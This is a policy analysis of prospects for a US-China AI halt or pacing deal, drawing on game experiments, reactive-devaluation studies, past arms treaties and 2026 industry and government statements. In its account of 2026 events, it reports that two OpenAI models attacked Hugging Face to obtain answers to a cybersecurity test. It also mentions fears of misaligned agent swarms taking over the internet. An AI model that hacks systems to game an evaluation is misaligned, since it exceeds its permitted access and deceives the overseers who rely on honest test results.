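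Parrack's estimate of a nine-to-one advantage in compute falls between those limits. The comparison is loose because countries don't contribute compute to a shared pool, but the reasoning behind it applies to a halt. A poor player has little to withhold and therefore little power to punish a rich one. Similarly, a follower's threat to resume training would not worry a leader that could also resume and stay ahead, unless the leader thought the follower's models were dangerous in themselves.

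Wang and colleagues repeated the game without a threshold and again found that pairs earned most when the richer player was also the more productive. In the threshold game this benefit disappeared, and unequal wealth lowered joint earnings regardless of which player was more productive. A halt resembles the threshold game because it protects neither country if one of them goes on to build the dangerous model. Pacing may be closer to the game without a threshold if each month of delay adds some safety. Unequal stakes may therefore obstruct a halt more than they obstruct pacing.

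Even the game without a threshold is more favorable to the poorer player than a halt would be to the trailing power. The players split the pool equally, so full cooperation leaves them with equal earnings, whereas a joint halt would preserve the leader's advantage.

### The same proposal from different authors

During the Cold War, Constance Stillinger and other researchers asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic cuts in American and Soviet nuclear arms. Everyone heard the same plan, but the researchers varied its supposed author. When they named President Ronald Reagan, 90 percent of respondents thought the plan favoured the United States or was even-handed. That share was 80 percent when they named unspecified policy analysts, and 44 percent when they named the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

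Reactive devaluation is psychologists' term for thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Stillinger and Lee Ross introduced the idea in 1988, and Ross returned to it in the chapter *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995).

In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested reactive devaluation with real documents from a live conflict. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to Israel's government. The terms came from the participants' own side, so they can hardly explain the lower rating. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

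The second study also found distrust within one side. Jewish "hawks" and Arab participants both judged a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government to be relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not. An American president who negotiated a halt could meet the same reaction from American hawks, even if the terms favoured the United States.

### Distrust of the terms and distrust of the source

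Tavoni's players did not know who the others were and had no history with them, so any harm that inequality did in that game came from the terms. In the arms-reduction survey the terms never changed, so the 46-point difference between Reagan and Gorbachev came from who was named as the proposer. Bad terms and a distrusted proposer can each produce resistance alone, and fixing one may not fix the other. People who assume that a rival's offer hides a trick may still reject it if the terms improve, and a bad bargain is still unfair when someone they trust proposes it.

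In practice the two causes overlap, because people often treat a proposal's author as evidence about its terms. This can be rational. Suppose Chinese experts cannot tell whether a draft trigger is even-handed or tilted towards the United States, and think both equally likely. If Washington would propose the draft 80 percent of the time if it were tilted and 40 percent of the time if it were even-handed, an American proposal raises the probability of a tilt from 50 to 67 percent. A proposal from someone equally willing to propose either kind would leave it at 50 percent. If the Chinese experts could check the effect of every clause themselves, they would learn nothing more about the terms from knowing who proposed them.

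A halt trigger is hard to check in this way because Chinese evaluators cannot test the closed American models. The pedestrians surveyed about an arms plan had a similar problem, since few could have worked out how the cuts would affect the nuclear balance. Some of their devaluation of the plan may have been a sensible guess rather than prejudice.

A direct test would show Americans and Chinese the same draft agreement for a joint AI halt, randomly varying which country is described as ahead and who is said to have proposed the draft. If Chinese respondents rejected the halt even when they believed a Chinese scientist had proposed it, the problem would be its terms. They would be objecting to the proposer instead if they accepted the draft from the scientist but rejected it from the White House.

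Recent surveys on AI regulation offer only indirect evidence on this question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers seven countries and includes an experiment in which respondents chose between hypothetical sets of rules. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. American and Chinese respondents also preferred government authority over AI to company authority. The two publics therefore share some of the concern about AI that support for a halt would require, but people who want their own government to regulate AI may still reject a treaty drafted by a rival power.

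### From volunteers to governments

The people in these experiments were students, online workers and pedestrians, and those in the games played for little money. Tavoni's students could earn at most €40, while Wang's earned an average of about 61 yuan, or €8.50, in the two-player threshold game. Much higher stakes could make governments more careful to avert a disaster, but they also mean that a government loses more by accepting worse terms than a rival.

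Governments can use their intelligence services to examine a rival's programme, so they should rely less than a pedestrian does on who made an offer. Domestic politics probably has the opposite effect. A leader who signs an unpopular treaty may lose office or face a revolt by the armed forces, whereas a student who pays too much into the account loses a few euros. Officials who privately trust an offer may have to reject it because their supporters don't trust it.

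The games also remove most of the disagreement about the danger. Tavoni's players all knew that €120 would save them and that failure carried a 50 percent risk. No government knows how capable an AI model would have to be to become catastrophic. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes a version with 240 players in which some groups know the exact threshold and others face an uncertain one, in some cases with early warnings. This version is closer to the AI problem, because two governments could dispute both where the danger begins and who should bear the burden of avoiding it.

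### When the leader makes the offer

If the United States proposed a joint halt, China would have both reasons for suspicion, because the terms would leave China behind and would come from the country that gained from them. A Chinese proposal for a separate halt would give the United States the same two reasons. If each government proposes the version it prefers, it gives the other evidence that the offer is self-serving.

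An offer is harder to dismiss when it requires a concession from the side making it. If the United States proposed a separate halt, or a joint one with a restart that favoured China, Chinese officials would have less reason to suspect a trick in the terms. The Israeli study gives reason not to expect too much from this, because participants devalued even a plan their own side had written. Concessions can also lose support at home, particularly if an enthusiastic response from Beijing convinces American hawks that the deal must be bad for them.

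The survey on nuclear cuts suggests that a leader might lose little domestic support by letting independent experts propose the trigger. Support was only 10 points lower when the proposal was attributed to analysts than when it was attributed to Reagan. The survey polled Americans and not Soviet citizens, so it doesn't show whether Chinese respondents would see such experts as neutral. A panel chosen by both governments would have a better chance of being seen that way than an American company. Anthropic would be at a particular disadvantage, because *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacked it for urging Washington to slow China's AI development instead of advocating cooperation.

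The language around an offer may also affect how people receive it. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argued that Amodei's description of China as a grave danger would make Western publics less willing to cooperate with it. Falcucci cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary had that effect but does not name it, so the letter is weak evidence. If the effect is real, an American leader who justified a halt by stressing the Chinese threat would make people in both countries more distrustful of offers from the other side, however fair the terms.

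## Past arms agreements that fixed an unequal position

Governments have considered several arms deals that, like a halt trigger, would have stopped some military activity while one side was ahead. Japan accepted a smaller navy than its rivals in 1922 but gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused an American plan to control atomic energy. China denounced a nuclear test ban in 1963 but signed a stricter one in 1996. In 1972 the United States agreed to have fewer missiles than the Soviet Union. Diplomatic papers often record what officials said about these deals in private as well as in public.

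### The Baruch Plan, 1946

Only the United States had atomic bombs when Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, control the world's uranium and thorium, and license and inspect all other atomic work. Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), required the control system to be working first, with punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of how to make them.

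Other countries would therefore have submitted to control while American factories went on producing bombs. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for the US Congress, shows that American officials intended this. Baruch had built on a report in which two groups of advisers, under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, reassured Americans that all the operating plants would be on their soil during the transition, so the United States would have the advantage if the scheme broke down.

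Vannevar Bush, a scientist in Acheson's group, wanted the United States to give up the bomb in stages. The country had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Bush argued that giving up the bomb in one step would make the Soviet Union the stronger power.

The technical consultants who had designed the scheme disliked the idea of a timetable. They thought it would imply distrust and make the plan look so American that other countries would be prejudiced against it, a reaction close to what psychologists later called reactive devaluation. They wrote the section on it anyway because they expected someone else to do so if they refused.

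The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. Governments would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Committees would then work out how to check compliance and punish violators, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had bombs, so only it would have disarmed. Wu notes that even the Soviet side recognised there was no guarantee that a second agreement, on control, would follow the first. Under either order, one side had to rely on the other's promise, which is the commitment problem that Fearon later described.

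To offset the inequality, the American plan offered other countries licences for peaceful atomic research and power, and would have spread the authority's plants around the world. But these benefits depended on an authority that did not yet exist, and the Americans never said when they would give up their own bombs. Truman told Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. When Soviet negotiators asked for a date, the Americans said only that they would destroy their bombs once safeguards protected everyone.

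On 31 December 1946, 10 of the commission's 12 members approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had failed by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US Energy Department history. By September 1949 the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb.

Better terms might not have won Soviet acceptance of the Baruch Plan. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan in October 1946 as a way to preserve the American monopoly. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones. Gromyko was recalling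 this in old age, but his account is more believable because it undermines the official Soviet position he himself had presented.

Molotov's complaint described the terms fairly but was probably not the reason for the refusal. The unequal order of steps gave Stalin a respectable public argument for doing what he meant to do anyway. He was also not behind for long. Bush and another science adviser, James Conant, had expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and they were about right.

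### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

Japan was also behind when US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington in November 1921, but it signed the resulting treaty. Hughes proposed that the naval powers abandon their programmes for building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and scrap some older ones. The treaty capped the capital ships of the United States and Britain at 525,000 tons each and those of Japan at 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

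Japanese naval experts had wanted 70 percent of American strength instead of 60. Hughes answered in a telegram to Tokyo, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He wrote that he had counted the ships each navy possessed, including the finished portion of those under construction, rather than choosing a ratio for Japan. On that count, Japan was nearer to 50 percent than to 60. He saw only two options, to compete or to stop where they were. An American negotiator could defend a joint halt on AI the same way, because it too would treat each country's present position as fair.

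Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, had good reasons to accept. A treaty would limit the American fleet as well as his own, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains, and Japan could not easily afford a race to build warships. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* adds that Prime Minister Takahashi Korekiyo wanted to spend the savings on education and infrastructure.

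In early December 1921, Kato told Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that he still believed Japan was entitled to 70 percent, and asked how he could justify 60 to his own people. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting 15 years later at which an American diplomat read out the minutes of this discussion. Kato wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans meant to scrap. He also suggested that the United States stop fortifying Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, since news of building work there always alarmed the Japanese public. In return, Japan would leave Formosa and some other islands unfortified.

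Japan's negotiator got most of what he asked for in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Japan kept the battleship *Mutsu*, but the Americans could finish two more battleships and the British could build two new ones. The treaty froze fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Japan's outlying islands, but not in Hawaii.

The freeze on bases helped Japan much more than it hurt the United States. In exchange for an unequal ratio, Hughes agreed not to build major bases in Guam and the Philippines, which he believed Congress would never fund in peacetime anyway. Without them, the American navy would struggle to fight near Japan, so the smaller Japanese fleet would dominate the western Pacific.

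The bargain held for more than a decade, but many Japanese naval officers never accepted it. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the ambassador explained that Japan wanted an end to "the ratio system". According to *Full Security*, a newspaper report from that month on Papers Past, he had also said that Japan would discard half its navy if all three powers accepted the same maximum. This was a demand for parity, though it sounded generous. If Japan had halved its 315,000 tons of capital ships and the United States had matched it at that level, the Americans would have had to scrap 367,500 tons, or 70 percent of their allowance.

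The treaty expired at the end of 1936. That year, Britain suggested separately renewing the freeze on bases, which had made the ratio acceptable to Japan. An American official noted that Japan wanted the renewal too, but the United States refused because it had conceded the freeze in return for a general settlement that Japan had since abandoned.

Japan therefore signed in return for compensation but still resented the ratio. The civilians who valued the bargain also lost power. Takahashi, by then finance minister, was still resisting large increases in military spending when rebellious soldiers murdered him in February 1936. A Chinese or American leader who accepted unequal terms on AI would likewise need successors who thought the compensation worthwhile.

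### Nuclear test bans, 1963 and 1996

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could still test underground. China, which was still working on its first bomb, rejected the treaty within days.

Beijing objected that the three powers had stopped others from following them while keeping what they had. A Peking Radio broadcast quoted in Papers Past's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* called the treaty an attempt to "bind China hand and foot", a charge the State Department dismissed as propaganda. On 16 October 1964, the day China exploded its first bomb, the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) called the treaty a fraud meant to consolidate a nuclear monopoly. It pointed out that the United States had since carried out several dozen underground tests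 and was still making weapons based on earlier tests.

Those two points deserve an answer whatever China's motives were. A ban on an activity is least burdensome for those who have already learned most of what they can from it. A halt on AI training would have the same effect, since American companies would keep the methods and experience they gained from larger training runs.

China's counter-proposal was as one-sided as Gromyko's. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* proposed that every country give up nuclear weapons completely, beginning with an end to all tests and the closure of all foreign military bases. China had no nuclear weapons to destroy in 1963. The test ban treaty offered China nothing in return for giving up tests, and China did not sign it, so it remained free to test.

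Governments negotiated a ban on all nuclear explosions between 1994 and 1996. China had promised in 1993 to help conclude a treaty no later than 1996, but it did not want one much sooner. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reports that China and France both had reasons to prevent an early conclusion, and that China wanted to continue testing. According to notes on Chinese views kept by NRDC, an American environmental group, China needed a few more tests to develop explosives less likely to detonate by accident. Its weapons scientists were unsure they could finish by 1996.

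China carried out its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium starting the next day. In the announcement, which its UN ambassador circulated in *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Qin, 1996), China said it had built a "capable and effective" nuclear force. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty two months later.

China signed the test ban when it had enough weapons for its own purposes, though it still had far fewer than the United States. The announcement described China's capability as limited. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, record that in the early 1980s China said it would consider joining talks on strategic arms once the two superpowers had cut their arsenals by half. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" cuts.

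China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) reluctantly. Gill and Medeiros found that its military scientists had deep reservations, and that foreign pressure did much to overcome them. After France finished testing in January 1996, China was the only country still testing, and most of the developing countries it claimed to speak for wanted a ban. Japan suspended its grant aid to China in protest at the tests and said in March 1997 that it would restore it. Three Central Asian neighbours lodged formal protests. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary from Stanford's security research centre, CISAC, adds that Beijing wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth.

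The United States may also have offered China compensation for signing the test ban. A column in The Japan Times, *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), cites a newspaper report that Defense Secretary William Perry offered China technology for simulating nuclear tests on computers if it signed, though this account is third-hand and may be wrong. The offer would have suited China because simulation lets an experienced nuclear power keep working on its weapons under a ban. The United States also planned underground experiments in Nevada that stopped short of a nuclear chain reaction, as the Acronym Institute reported, and announcing them lost it goodwill in the negotiations.

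India refused to sign and called the ban "an unequal treaty", much as China had done in 1963. India's refusal was enough to keep the treaty from taking force, because all 44 countries on a named list, including India, had to join first. China had insisted that every country capable of testing be required to join. By May 1997 only India, Pakistan and North Korea among the 44 had not signed, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). India tested nuclear weapons the following year. The ban was still not in force when Johnson (2009) published *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations.

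### SALT I, 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union fixed a different kind of inequality, in which each side led in something. On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed an Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine missiles, and had added none since 1967. The Soviet Union had gone from about 1,000 land-based missiles to about 1,500 during the talks and was adding some 200 a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. *SALT I* (1972) barred both sides from starting to build more land-based launchers after 1 July. Each could add submarine missiles up to a limit if it dismantled older launchers.

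The Americans had other advantages that the agreement did not restrict. They were fitting their missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target, which gave them more warheads in total, and they had more long-range bombers. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the agreement as a holding action to give the two countries time to negotiate a fuller one.

Opponents in Washington nevertheless objected to the lower American numbers. According to a National Institute for Public Policy account of the debate (2022), supporters compared the terms with what the Soviet Union would have built without an agreement. At 200 missiles a year, it would have had about 2,500 on land after five years. Opponents compared what the agreement allowed each side and saw that the Soviet Union could have more launchers and heavier payloads.

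Senator Henry Jackson led the critics. He attached an amendment to the joint resolution, *Public Law 92-448* (1972), by which Congress approved the agreement on 30 September 1972. In the amendment, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Nixon administration supported the amendment, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*.

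The next agreement, reached at Vladivostok in 1974, nominally met Jackson's demand by setting the same overall ceiling on both countries' long-range missiles and bombers. Firmage and Henry point out that this ceiling left out American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, as well as British and French nuclear forces. The United States therefore had an advantage that the equal ceiling did not show, as it had under the unequal limits of 1972.

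The SALT limits lasted longer than planned. The United States kept observing them as a matter of policy until May 1986, when President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations and announced that the limits would no longer guide American decisions, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

Jackson's success matters for a halt trigger because his country was ahead in important ways when he objected. A rule that let Chinese companies keep training until their models matched the halted American ones could be safe for the United States and still look, in a Senate debate, like permission for China to do something Americans could not.

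### When trailing states signed

| Decision | The state's position at the time | How long the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Japan signs the naval treaty, 1922 | About half of American tonnage, facing a costly race | Until the end of 1936 |
| Soviet Union refuses the Baruch Plan, 1946 | Three years from its first bomb | Never began |
| China rejects the partial test ban, 1963 | 15 months from its first test | Never bound China |
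| Soviet Union signs SALT I, 1972 | Ahead in missiles, behind in warheads and bombers | Until 1986 |
| China signs the full test ban, 1996 | Limited but working nuclear force | Not legally in force by 2009 |
| India refuses the full test ban, 1996 | Two years from its 1998 tests | Never bound India |

All three refusals came from countries that wanted to be free to develop nuclear weapons and had good prospects of doing so. An agreement would have stopped them just short of something they valued highly. The two nuclear powers that signed while behind in some respect, the Soviet Union in 1972 and China in 1996, already had enough forces to deter an attack.

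Japan is the exception. It signed while clearly behind because it expected that, without a treaty, it would fall further behind or ruin its finances trying not to. It also received something valuable in return.

Countries changed their view of unequal bans as their own position improved. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to let the United States keep a nuclear monopoly, but it later helped write the 1963 treaty that China called a monopoly. China then signed the 1996 test ban that India called unequal. This suggests that complaints about inequality depend heavily on a country's own position. The complaints still had a basis, because each of those bans favoured the countries that had already tested.

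These few cases were chosen because they were unequal, so they cannot show how often unequal agreements succeed. They do suggest asking whether China expects its AI gap with the United States to close or widen. If Beijing expects to match American models within the two to eight months that most estimates imply, its position resembles that of 1963, and it has a strong reason to wait. If it expects the chip shortage to widen the gap, its position is closer to Japan's in 1921, and freezing the present gap might be better than racing.

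It is also harder to define how much is enough for AI. A small nuclear force can deter a much larger one because a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities. Nobody has identified a level of AI at which a trailing country could safely stop while its rival stayed ahead. The two unequal limits that both sides observed lasted only about 14 years each, and one of them had begun as a five-year measure. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades.

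### What governments could count

The older agreements limited things that outsiders could detect. The naval treaty named every battleship each country could keep. A ship due for scrapping had to lose its guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment within six months, and the owner had to finish disposing of it within 18. SALT I relied on each side's own satellites and other remote monitoring. Both governments promised not to interfere with or hide anything from this monitoring, so neither had to admit inspectors. Distant instruments can record the shock waves from underground nuclear explosions.

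A dangerous AI capability has no such outward sign. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. They conclude that neither inspections nor ceilings can work for AI.

That goes too far, because Dodge and Hochberg also want strict controls on advanced chips, including those already in circulation, and governments could not enforce these without tracking the hardware. But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, as Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 showed, while the number of battleships was a much better guide to a navy's strength in 1922.

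Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. This assumes that China would cheat successfully. Under a joint halt that both sides could verify, China would stay behind. The Soviet Union and China objected to earlier freezes because those would have kept them behind too.

Even when governments could count the weapons covered by an agreement, they competed in whatever it left out. The United States put more warheads on each missile while the number of missiles stayed fixed. Yamamoto Isoroku, the Japanese admiral who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, considered naval aviation the most urgent task while his colleagues argued about battleships. A halt on large training runs would likewise shift effort to more efficient methods.

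The 1996 nuclear test ban is the closest parallel to a training halt, because it prohibited a step in developing new weapons but left existing ones in place. John Holum, who directed the American arms control agency, told the negotiators that without tests the nuclear powers could not confidently develop devices such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. But the leading power could keep using its best AI models every day during a halt, whereas existing warheads mostly sit in storage.

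The largest difference from an AI halt is the kind of danger involved. In 1946 Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose between world peace and world destruction, but Stalin continued his bomb programme. That made sense for Moscow because a Soviet bomb would help deter an American one. A second AI system that no one could control would deter nobody, so a government that feared losing control would have a reason to accept unequal terms, which Stalin lacked.

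## American statements on slowing AI while keeping the lead

For much of 2026, American companies, officials and think tanks argued about whether to slow AI, but most agreed that the United States should stay ahead of China. A Chinese official deciding whether to trust an American halt trigger would have heard both messages.

### From a longer lead to a slower pace

Anthropic published *2028*, its essay on competition with China, on 14 May. The essay described one future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 and pulling further away, and another in which Chinese companies are only a few months behind. Anthropic urged Washington to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to data centres abroad, deter distillation and promote American AI in other countries, and hoped these steps might "lock in" the lead. It also supported safety talks with Chinese experts, but did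 not propose a slowdown.

By June, Anthropic had reported that its Claude models already wrote most of the code added to its codebase, and had warned that the world had no tools for deliberately pacing this process if it kept accelerating, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Then OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out the attack on Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several outside experts thought the episode might meet OpenAI's definition of "critical" risk, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this, though it shut down the unreleased model. The pledge works like a halt trigger for one company, with OpenAI itself deciding whether the condition has been met.

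On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The statement says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause. IFP, an American think tank, finds three claims in the statement: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down would help.

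Amodei asked for a slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of misaligned AI agents might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that researchers could now use the extra time well.

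His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

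Amodei distinguishes pacing from halting, so none of these steps is a halt trigger. He takes pacing to mean spending enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm that they are. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That is possible, but it may not reassure China, because if both countries slow equally, the follower's lag gets longer.

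In the November sequel, Amodei restated the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still opposed stopping AI development, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This is a kind of halt condition, but it includes no measurement, and Anthropic alone would judge whether it had been met.

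### Why a lead might make restraint affordable

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed any further. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons for fearing this. He expects Chinese developers to run risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He also thinks that even if those developers kept control of their models, China could use the models to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

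A lead therefore gives a country time for safety work. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Most estimates put China two to eight months behind, so the United States could not slow down that much on its own and be sure of staying ahead, but it could with the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wanted in May. The two essays are complementary on this reading, although Anthropic did not present the longer lead in May as a way to allow a slowdown.

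The United States may be able to slow down for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because a follower that learns from the leader slows down when the leader does, as in Gan's model. But the leader still loses the time it spends slowing down. A slowdown by democracies alone would shrink the American lead, so Amodei can promise to preserve it only if China agrees to slow down too or if export controls and measures against distillation hold China back.

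Anthropic gave two other reasons for wanting a large lead. If Chinese companies are close behind, American ones feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, but a lead over China would not stop American companies from racing each other. Amodei blames commercial incentives for making the dangers worse, and his second step is aimed at that problem.

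The other reason is leverage. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead.

Bessent gave no evidence that Beijing was talking because of the American lead, and China might also want talks because it fears the same dangers. Past arms agreements partly support his view, since Japan signed when it expected to fall further behind, while the Soviet Union and China refused when they expected to catch up. A lead seems to give a rival a reason to negotiate only if the rival expects the lead to last. Export controls could help create that expectation, but a country that signs for this reason may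 leave once its prospects improve, as Japan eventually did.

### The same lead seen from behind

Measures to build an AI lead look much the same whether the aim is restraint or dominance. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Chinese researchers responded that he wanted cooperation and containment at the same time. Some Americans read him the same way. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an AI cold war and quoted him as saying on television that he had "a hawkish position on China".

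Anthropic's description of its preferred future gives this suspicion some support. Anthropic hoped that the American lead would keep growing as it attracted allies, customers and skilled researchers, rather than shrink as American companies used it up on safety work. It also expected the United States to gain leverage over Beijing on trade and strategic competition as well as on AI. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably infer that accepting second place in AI would mean making other concessions later, which is the commitment problem Fearon described.

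Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but warns that a very large American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. In that case, a longer lead would make it easier for Washington to hold back but would also make Beijing more willing to take risks. A joint halt could reduce the pressure on Beijing if Beijing believed the American companies had really stopped.

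He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's argument. When Amodei writes about safety, he warns that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that AI will obey the government that owns it. Amodei partly answers this by claiming that a Chinese lead would be dangerous in either case. But if nobody can control the most capable models, both countries gain by stopping together, whereas if governments can control them, each has a strong reason to want them first.

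Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicts that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

### The fear that a halt lets China catch up

American officials mostly worried about losing the lead. In his June speech, Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September he said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). An official who believes this literally may not put even a grave shared danger ahead of relative position.

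President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within two days. At his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He complained that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He also denounced a "sick conspiracy" against AI and insisted that the United States keep its lead over China (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026).

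Trump was responding to calls for a slowdown. Bessent spoke before Amodei's essay appeared, and in June he treated a Chinese lead as a greater worry than safety and jobs. Neither was considering a joint halt that both countries could verify. Their argument is strongest against the United States slowing down alone, and Amodei partly agrees, since he would limit any such slowdown to the length of the American lead.

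Leavy argues that even Amodei's limited plan would be self-sabotage. He sees two ways for a country to win in AI: reaching superintelligence first, or publishing the open model that everyone else builds on. He thinks slowing down threatens the first, and requiring models to have an owner who can withdraw them if they are dangerous threatens the second. China already leads in open models, and Leavy cites three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months.

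Bessent told Congress on 15 September that the United States needed more open models to compete with China, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026). A halt trigger that barred the release of open weights would therefore conflict with a stated American aim as well as with China's present strategy.

Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing wants arms control because it is behind, and they distrust even agreements that bind both countries. They expect that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They add that arms control prevents the side that complies from learning about the weapons it has given up, while the side that cheats keeps learning.

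Their evidence about China itself comes mainly from trade, where they say Beijing has accepted the benefits of agreements and avoided the obligations. Their examples of cheating on arms control come from Germany after the First World War and from the Soviet Union. This evidence is a reason to demand strong verification, but it does not show that China would cheat on a halt it also needed for its own safety. Their argument about unequal enforcement is harder to dismiss. Chinese inspectors could learn about American companies from lawsuits, journalists and employees willing to talk, while American inspectors would have far fewer such sources in China.

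A longer lead would give the United States more time to detect a secret Chinese programme before it caught up, which could also make an American government more willing to sign.

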